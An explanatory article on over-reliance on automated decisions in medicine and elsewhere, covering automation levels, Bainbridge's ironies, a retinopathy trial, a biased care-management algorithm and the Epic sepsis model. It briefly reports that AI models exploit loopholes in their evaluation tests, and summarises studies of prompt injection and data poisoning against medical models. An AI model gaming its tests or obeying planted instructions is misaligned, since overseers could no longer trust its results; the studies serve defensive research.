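# Over-reliance on fully automated AI decisions and the loss of human expertise

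## What a fully automated decision is, and why it may need skilled people

In automated decision-making, a computer system settles a question that a person would otherwise have settled, such as whether a patient should see a specialist or whether a claimant gets a benefit. The systems range from short lists of rules to models trained on millions of past cases, and many are accurate. Much of the worry about them concerns the people who are supposed to notice when a system goes wrong and take over. If the system usually works, these people may come to accept its errors without checking, and over the years they may lose the skill they need to take over. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits decades before today's AI existed.

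### Degrees of automation

A widely used scale of automation goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) lists its ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, from a complete list down to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells people, at level 8 it tells them only if they ask, at level 9 it tells them only if it is programmed to, and at level 10 it acts without involving them at all.

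Levels 2 to 4 are decision support, in which a system advises and a person decides. A fully automated decision takes effect without a person having judged the case, as at levels 7 to 10. Levels 5 and 6 are harder to place because a person can stop the system, but the scale does not record whether that person judged the case. As Cummings notes, it deals with who has the authority to make the final decision.

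Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by applying the levels separately to each stage of a task. A system may run at level 10 for gathering information and at level 4 for making the choice. Someone with full authority over the choice may then see only what an automated process has already selected.

### A clerk with forty seconds

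A clerk in a benefits office might see only a claimant's name, the system's recommendation to refuse, and two buttons. The clerk may overrule any recommendation and has forty seconds for each file. This is level 5, or level 6 if the refusal goes out automatically when the time is up. The decision is still fully automated, even though an organisation chart would show a human decision-maker, because nothing on the screen could point the clerk to a different answer. Overruling would be a guess, and more time with the same screen would not help.

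If the screen also shows the claimant's papers, forty seconds is enough for a clerk to see that a passport has expired, but far too little to weigh a disputed medical history. A clerk who does not know the entitlement rules may be unable to judge the case even after reading every page. Within an hour, the same clerk can therefore decide one case and merely approve the algorithm's result in another. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to decide for themselves.

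Over-reliance means accepting a system's output despite having the means to see that it was wrong. The clerk with the bare screen had no such means, so this was not over-reliance, and the fault lies with whoever designed the workstation.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. The system ran by itself unless an operator stepped in, and operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They had very little to base a veto on, because their displays were confusing and often incorrect and they had too little training in such a complex system.

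A signature does not settle whether a decision is fully automated, because the person who signed could have refused but may not have looked at the case. The same is true of a rule that a human must make the final decision, such as the one *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports for the most consequential systems in Canada's federal government. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention. The log of such a session would still show a human approval at every step.

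Counting how often people overrule the system is not a much better test, because a clerk who never overrules it may have an excellent system or may be approving its recommendations without checking them. An office could find out which by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the clerk rejects.

### A machine that works alone, and how to read its score

Eye care offers a real case of a machine working without a person. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best when the disease is found early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, a system that looks for the disease in the family doctor's practice with no eye specialist present.

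The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US practices in 2017. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course and then took four retinal photographs of each patient. The software checked whether the images were good enough and, if so, reported whether it had detected more than mild disease. Expert photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic images and retinal scans of the same patients, and readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. Of the 900 people, 819 had both a result from the software and a grading from the readers.

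| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The trial's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ slightly because they come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the investigators began seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases of the disease, and they used the model to correct the specificity for this.

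A separate figure, the *positive predictive value*, measures how likely a flag is to be right. In this trial it was 173 of 238, or about 73%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is, and about 24% of the patients in this trial had it. If only 5% did, the same system would produce roughly 44 correct flags and 99 false ones per thousand people, so a flag would be right about three times in ten.

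Many diagnostic systems compute a score for each patient and flag everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more people who have the disease, but also more who don't. The *area under the curve* summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An earlier laboratory study of the retinopathy algorithm had found 0.980. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an outside check of a sepsis detection model already in use in hospitals that found 0.63. Because the area under the curve doesn't depend on which threshold a clinic uses, even a high value can't be used to work out how many patients the clinic will miss.

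The retinopathy trial is fairly strong evidence about a machine working on its own. IDx, the maker, paid for it, but an outside firm locked the system before the trial began and denied the company access to it and to the results until the end. Forty patients had no usable expert grading, but the investigators calculated that even if the system had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. They cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had lower sensitivities, of 33%, 34% and 73%, against the same grading standard. The comparison is loose because those studies involved different patients.

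An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to a stricter reference standard, and to photographs taken by less practised staff and a less selected group of patients, both of which are normal in a clinic.

The system's decision is fully automated only when it clears a patient, because nobody looks at that patient's images. An eye specialist judges each flagged case. Of the 581 people the system cleared, 25 (about 4%) had the disease, though it flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form. It also cleared six of the eleven people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The system was not built to look for glaucoma, and the investigators caution that the trial was not designed to measure such misses.

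### Autonomous medicine in late 2026

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that it allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that the product is now called LumineticsCore. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites its maker's report that more than 1,000 clinics have it, and also lists a competitor, EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. These products are autonomous in the limited sense that no physician reviews the image at the point of care, and their output is a referral decision, not a final diagnosis. The manufacturer of IDx-DR takes on the liability by contract, which is still unusual. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of another such system, AEYE-DS, report three prospective studies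 of it in over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

*From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026), a review by orthopaedic surgeons and engineers, places the complete automation of medical tasks far in the future. That may be right for orthopaedics, but one screening question in one disease was fully automated eight years ago. Regulators are already considering wider automation. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026, which does not commit the agency to any policy, sorts devices that use generative AI by how independently they act and by how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the most independent actions include prescribing medication.

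Few AI devices on the market have evidence even as good as IDx-DR's. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reviewed every AI medical device the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Sánchez stresses that even when a device that advises clinicians is accurate, this does not show that the clinicians who use it become more accurate.

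### Bainbridge's ironies

People who worry about a machine's errors usually propose keeping a person nearby. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why that is harder than it sounds. It describes chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

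Operators need regular practice to stay skilled enough to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth around its target. Physical skills decay without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Yet taking over requires more skill than an ordinary day does, since something is probably wrong with the plant. Operators also have little time to prepare. Bainbridge noted that in plants under manual control, operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which is not possible in an emergency.

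Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in installing a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then giving the operator the "impossible task" of checking those decisions.

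She concluded that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those in her day, who had controlled plants by hand before monitoring automated ones. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because normal work gives operators almost no practice.

Bainbridge argued from studies of attention, memory and manual control, and did not measure how much skill the operators of automated plants had lost. Others saw this kind of job spreading, and in the same year the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Her account applies most directly where an organisation relies on a particular person to take over when the automation fails. The staff who photograph retinas in a family practice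 never knew how to read the images, so they have no skill to lose. The relevant skill belongs to the ophthalmologists and graders elsewhere, who would have to notice if the system began to miss disease.

### The argument in six steps

Bainbridge's reasoning, extended to systems that learn from data, is an argument against trusting a fully automated decision based on its accuracy alone.

1. A system works towards a fixed objective, a quantity that its builders chose and fitted to past cases.
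2. Conditions change, or people manipulate the system, and its output gives no sign that it has begun to fail.
3. Someone must then notice the failure and take over.
4. People who rely on the system notice less.
5. They also lose the skill to take over, or never gain it.
6. So automation can be less safe than the system's test score suggests.

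## Fixed objectives, and how they can be gamed or tampered with

Hospital databases don't record how much care a person needs, so a system that ranks patients for extra care is trained to predict something they do record, such as medical bills. The quantity a model learns to predict from past cases is called the *label*. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Label bias* occurs when the label is a proxy that differs systematically from the real outcome. A system can then meet its objective and still decide badly, and more training data won't fix this because it only improves the prediction of medical bills.

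A label also leaves out some of what people care about in a decision. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs" for these factors, which the label captures only in part. For example, a doctor choosing whom to enrol in a care programme may want to know whether the patient has anyone at home to help, which medical bills don't show.

Even a decent proxy can become unreliable once decisions depend on it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose a health service judges clinics by the share of appointments that take place within a week of booking. A clinic can improve its figure by hiring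 another doctor, but it can also do so by refusing to take bookings more than a week ahead. Patients then have to keep phoning, and the real wait gets longer even as the figure improves.

A system's own training can also put pressure on a measure, because it rewards whatever scores well. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that general-purpose AI models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests used to evaluate them.

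### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose Anna and Ruth both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure, and are equally ill. Anna lives near the hospital, sees three specialists and cost her insurer $12,000 last year. Ruth works shifts an hour away, misses appointments and cost $5,000. A model predicts next year's cost as $2,000 plus 80% of last year's, which gives $11,600 for Anna and $6,000 for Ruth. A programme that enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 accepts Anna and rejects Ruth. It also accepts a man with only two of the four illnesses, because he cost $10,500 last year and his predicted cost is $10,400.

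A year later, Anna has cost about $11,600 and Ruth about $6,000, so the predictions were right. If analysts retrain the model on the new data, they will again find that people like Ruth cost little, partly because the programme turned them away. Nobody entered a false figure and nothing malfunctioned. Spending was a poor measure of illness before anyone made it a target, so this isn't strictly a case of Goodhart's law.

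### The audit of a care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that a real system worked much like this. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people a year.

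The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 49,618 patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. They could compare each patient's score with their later medical costs and with how ill they were.

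The algorithm did well at its own objective, predicting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. This was because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

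In the audit's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on patients' actual health, which is not available to any algorithm in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what an improved algorithm would achieve.

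A separate experiment comes closer to such a forecast. The researchers trained three new models the same way, each on a different label and again without race as an input, and looked at the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
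| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels is defensible, since the programme exists partly to save money. Moving from the top row to the bottom row reduces the costs captured by about a quarter and nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Using a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to bring such changes into a future version, but that does not show what hospitals use today.

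### What later work adds

In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) review seven disputed medical algorithms and agree that choosing a better target can fix or prevent label bias, at least in some cases. They warn against leaving the predictions alone and forcing equal selection rates across groups instead. Their example is lung cancer screening, where scans are expected to do more good than harm above a risk of about 2%. To screen every group at the rate for White patients, a clinic would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with a risk of only 1.2% and refuse Black people with a risk of 2.5%. This would leave some people in each of these groups worse off.

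Diagnosis can be a flawed clinical proxy, as cost is. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examined a diabetes model trained on whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. People who rarely see a doctor can have diabetes without a diagnosis, so the model underestimated risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The care-management audit may have understated the true gap for a similar reason, because it counted chronic conditions from medical records, which miss illnesses that no doctor has recorded.

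In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the care-management data, using the synthetic version that Obermeyer's team released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The prediction averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed, but only because its errors cancelled out. It was 0.78 too low in the sickest third of the records and too high everywhere else. For the 3% of records with the most earlier illness, the score implied 4.3 conditions, while the records showed 7.7.

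The same analysis divides the racial gap into two parts. First, Black patients were more often in the sickest third (49% of their records, against 33% for White patients), where the score understated everyone's illness. Second, within that third, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. A model trained directly on health had no detectable racial gap within any third, though a small gap remained overall.

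Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the released data to argue that, contrary to common belief, more input data can make a model worse. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

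Arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime, illustrate their explanation. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, then of two people with the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because heavy policing turns a larger share of offences into arrests. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again, so adding the neighbourhood to the model improves its prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime. The paper's general rule, proved for models linear in the added input, is to leave out an input if its correlations with the proxy and the real outcome have opposite signs when the other inputs are held fixed. The correlation with the real outcome can't be computed from a dataset that records only the proxy, so someone who knows the field has to judge it.

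*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the hospital could have found the problem before using the algorithm by checking the score against clinical records for each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for choosing the less biased label from a sample of only 1,024 patients. But *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, which is well measured and reliably predicts the use of care. These claims are compatible, because the check against clinical records works if someone has thought to ask whether spending means the same thing for different groups of patients and has health data to compare it with.

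### Gaming by people who gain from the decision

Nobody was trying to mislead the care-management algorithm, but people do try when money depends on a score. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers more for sicker members, and a formula computes each member's risk score largely from the diagnoses on file. In the traditional public scheme, diagnoses have little effect on most payments. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that the same people get risk scores 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in the public scheme.

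This need not all be fraud. An insurer can send nurses to members' homes to look for conditions that their doctors never recorded, and some of those conditions are real. The formula pays the same for a genuine illness, a trivial one and an invented one. Medicare responds by cutting all private plans' scores by a set percentage, which recovers money on average but is unfair to any plan that records diagnoses honestly. Auditors can also compare a sample of diagnoses with the medical charts. A hospital that trained its model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost would have to watch for the same behaviour if anyone's income came to depend on the number of conditions recorded.

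### Inputs altered to cause an error

An attacker may instead change the input for a single case. An image classifier uses the values of many thousands of pixels. Changing one pixel by an amount far too small to see has almost no effect on the result, but an attacker can choose thousands of such changes so that their effects add up. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) tried this on classifiers for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, each of which was right on roughly nine in ten ordinary images. Accuracy fell to zero or close to it on the altered images, which looked the same as the originals to a human viewer. The researchers had full access to the models for this test, which an outsider rarely has, so the result shows how fragile the classifiers were but not how often clinics are attacked.

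In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, filed a complaint against Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. According to the complaint, he used a program to place very large sell orders in a stock-index future and cancel them before anyone could buy. The orders were visible to the whole market, but they were misleading because he intended to cancel them. Other traders, many of them using automated systems, treat waiting orders as evidence of supply and demand, so the price tended to fall and Sarao profited. The regulator put the selling pressure from these orders at nearly $200 million on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Economists still dispute how much he contributed to the crash. A 2016 court order required him to pay more than $38 million and permanently banned him from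 trading.

Language models are open to another kind of altered input because they receive instructions and data in the same form. A *hidden instruction*, also called a prompt injection, is text placed in a document or image to change what the model does with it. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried 594 prompt injections on four commercial models that interpret medical images. All four models were susceptible, and some of the instructions were too small or too faint for a person to notice.

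False information can mislead a model even without an attacker, since a typing error or bad transcription can put a false detail into a patient record. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers repeated the invented detail or built on it. Instructing the models to use only verified information lowered the average from 66% to 44%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are dated.

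Hospitals can reduce these risks, but not eliminate them, by controlling who can write to the files a system reads, testing systems on altered inputs before use, and limiting what a model may do based on text from outside.

### Corrupted training data

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone plants false examples in a model's training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one in every 100,000 units of training text with fabricated vaccine misinformation. The model then produced about 5% more harmful medical content than a clean one. The increase was modest, but it took very little text, and developers who train on the open web cannot read everything they collect.

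The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean ones. The researchers caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' statements against a database of established medical relationships, but this method depends on people keeping the database correct.

### What a person checking the output can catch

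The usual safeguard against these failures is to have a person check the result before it takes effect. This works for some of them. A doctor will stop a recommended dose that is a hundred times too high, and a clerk will stop a claim from someone listed as 190 years old. Sánchez similarly points out that clinicians can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use failed to reveal that a deployed sepsis model had become unreliable across patients as a group.

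The care-management audit contains a rare direct test of whether doctors correct an algorithm's bias. Doctors reviewed the patients who scored above the 55th percentile, using extra information from their records, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. A random draw from people with the same scores would have been 18.3% Black, and the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.83). The enrolled patients also had about as many chronic conditions as the random draw. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, which if anything overstates the correction. The test is imperfect, since eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

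The doctors did no better because they saw one patient at a time. Ruth's doctor can see from her file that she has four illnesses and a middling score, and may well think she deserves a place, but nothing in the file shows that thousands of patients like her have scores that are too low. To see that, someone has to collect the scores, sort them by group and compare them with later illness. This is still human oversight, but it requires an analyst with a database and a good question, and adding more doctors to approve individual cases would not replace it.

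A specialist who reads an invisibly altered image without knowing the machine's answer will usually read it correctly, because the image looks the same to a human eye. The specialist won't see the alteration, but will then find that the two answers disagree. A person who only looks over the machine's report has no separate reading to compare it with, and may be inclined to accept it through automation bias. In the retinopathy screening described earlier, nobody looks at the images of patients the system clears, so an image altered to hide disease would pass unless the clinic rechecked a sample.

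A poisoned language model is harder to detect in this way. Its false statements are fluent and look like its true ones, so a reader must already know the medicine to spot them.

### People use proxies too

Human decision-makers have these problems too. Doctors judge need from how a patient looks, how often the patient comes in and how forcefully the patient complains, which are also proxies. The biased costs in the audit resulted from human decisions. Obermeyer's team cite research on doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance, and a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The audit did not test whether doctors choosing without an algorithm would have enrolled a fairer group, and it gives little reason to assume they would have.

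Doctors' errors and an algorithm's errors differ in how they are distributed and how easily they can be corrected. A doctor with a bad rule of thumb misjudges the patients in one practice, and a colleague may use a different rule. A hospital network that buys one algorithm applies the same mistake to every patient, and a person who learns how to exploit the algorithm can do so wherever it is used. However, the algorithm had recorded a score for every patient, and the manufacturer could rerun it with a new label and remove most of the measured bias, which can't be done with the past decisions of several thousand doctors.

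People are also easy to deceive with forgeries designed to fool them. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used software to add tumours to real lung scans and remove them from others, then showed the scans to three experienced radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in nearly all the scans with an added tumour and called more than nine in ten of those with a removed tumour healthy. They still made most of these errors after the researchers told them that some scans were fake. The forgeries also fooled a cancer-detection program, so having both a person and a machine read each scan would have given little protection. The better defence is for the scanner to digitally sign each file when it creates it, so that the hospital can detect any later change before anyone interprets the image.

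## When conditions change after a system is built

A system with a sensible objective can fail, even when nobody is trying to deceive it, because its cases have changed. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was built on and those it now handles. It happens over time, as when a new disease reaches a hospital, or when a hospital buys a system trained on patients elsewhere. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* notes that such changes can be gradual, sudden or seasonal. The system's answers keep the same format throughout, so they look as trustworthy as before.

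### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the information a system receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and blood results, and Y the outcome it predicts, such as whether the patient has sepsis. P(X), the probability of X, is how often each kind of patient turns up. P(Y) is how common the outcome is. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, is how likely the outcome is for patients with a particular set of inputs. A prediction model is an estimate of P(Y|X) based on past cases.

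Researchers call a change in P(X) *covariate shift* or case-mix shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of a hospital that updates its diagnostic screening. Results the model relied on become scarce, and results it rarely saw in training become common. The new results may be just as informative, but the model had too few examples to learn what they mean. A new mix of patients would do no harm if the model had P(Y|X) right for every possible patient. But real models are least accurate for the kinds of patients they had the least data on, and a shift in P(X) can make those patients much more common.

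An AI system can fail after a change that a person would consider trivial. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Rosenbluth quotes the London gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, who warns that even different ceiling lighting can make an AI's results completely wrong. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a skin-lesion competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the different diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of image to 58.8% on a more varied set, partly because that set included diagnoses missing from the training data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve.

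A change in P(Y) is *label shift*, or event-rate shift. It occurs when a family practice starts using an eye hospital's screening software. Fewer of the practice's patients have the disease, but a diseased retina looks the same in both places.

A change in P(Y|X), called *concept drift*, means that the same inputs now imply a different risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learns to predict death from COVID-19 using patients from before the vaccines. The model would dangerously overestimate the risk after vaccination became widespread. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) followed patients at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality among those with sepsis associated with the virus fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to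 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis held steady at about 14.5%. Some of the fall may reflect a milder mix of patients, which would be a change in P(X).

P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all the patients who turn up, so the outcome can't become rarer unless the mix of patients, P(X), or the relation, P(Y|X), changes. How a change is classified also depends on what the system records. If a model has no input for vaccination, the arrival of vaccines changes P(Y|X), because patients with the same inputs as before now have a lower risk. If it does have that input, vaccines change P(X) as well, though a model trained before they existed would have no examples of vaccinated patients to learn from.

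### The same test where the disease is rarer

The retinopathy system from the 2018 trial shows how much a change in P(Y) can do by itself. If its headline sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% stay constant, its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where *prevalence* is the share of screened people who have the disease. The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line adds the false ones. With a prevalence of 24%, this gives 0.209 ÷ (0.209 + 0.071), or about 75%.

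| Per 1,000 people screened | 24% have the disease | 5% have it | 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 209 | 44 | 9 |
| False flags | 71 | 88 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 33% | 9% |
| Diseased people cleared | 31 | 6 | 1 |
| Share of cleared people who have the disease | 4.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Specialists review every result except clearances, and clearances become more reliable as the disease becomes rarer. The main harms of moving the system to a healthier population are therefore extra work for specialists and worry for patients.

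The trial's 24% prevalence was partly due to how it recruited patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report that 319 of the 819 patients came from a deliberate search for people with poorly controlled blood sugar, and 101 of these had the disease. Among the other 500, the prevalence was about 19%, and at that rate roughly 69% of flags would be correct.

A different system had a more extreme version of this problem at a family practice in Western Australia. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports that only two of the 193 patients screened over six months needed a referral. The software flagged both of them and 15 others, so 12% of its flags were right. Its specificity was 92%, almost the same as the 93% it had scored on a database of images, but the prevalence was one in a hundred, compared with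 roughly one in three in typical test databases. The inputs differed too, as dirty lenses and uneven light caused some of the false flags. The researchers recommended that an ophthalmologist look at flagged images before anyone refers the patient.

Sensitivity and specificity can vary in practice. Sensitivity is usually lower in a clinic with many early, faint cases than in one that sees advanced disease. It also depends on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another.

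### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic had built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

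Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, and 12% of these involved sepsis. It caught 843 sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and missed 1,709. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have made the most difference for them.

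Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. With a higher threshold, the model would also miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed.

Most of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Both are proxies, and the second credits a model with detecting sepsis that a doctor has already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's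 analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

### Why the wards had not noticed

At the Michigan rates, about 18 of a nurse's 100 patients would trigger an alert, but only two of those 18 would have sepsis. Another four or five patients would develop sepsis without triggering an alert.

The 16 false alarms look like reasonable caution, since sepsis kills quickly and most warnings about rare dangers are false. The missed cases are even less noticeable. A doctor recognises the illness from the patient's condition, treats it, and has no reason to check whether the software should have issued an alert earlier. Some correct alerts also arrive after the doctor has begun treatment, which makes them seem to match good clinicians' judgment. A model with twice the sensitivity would have caught two more patients in the hundred, a difference nobody could distinguish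 from luck.

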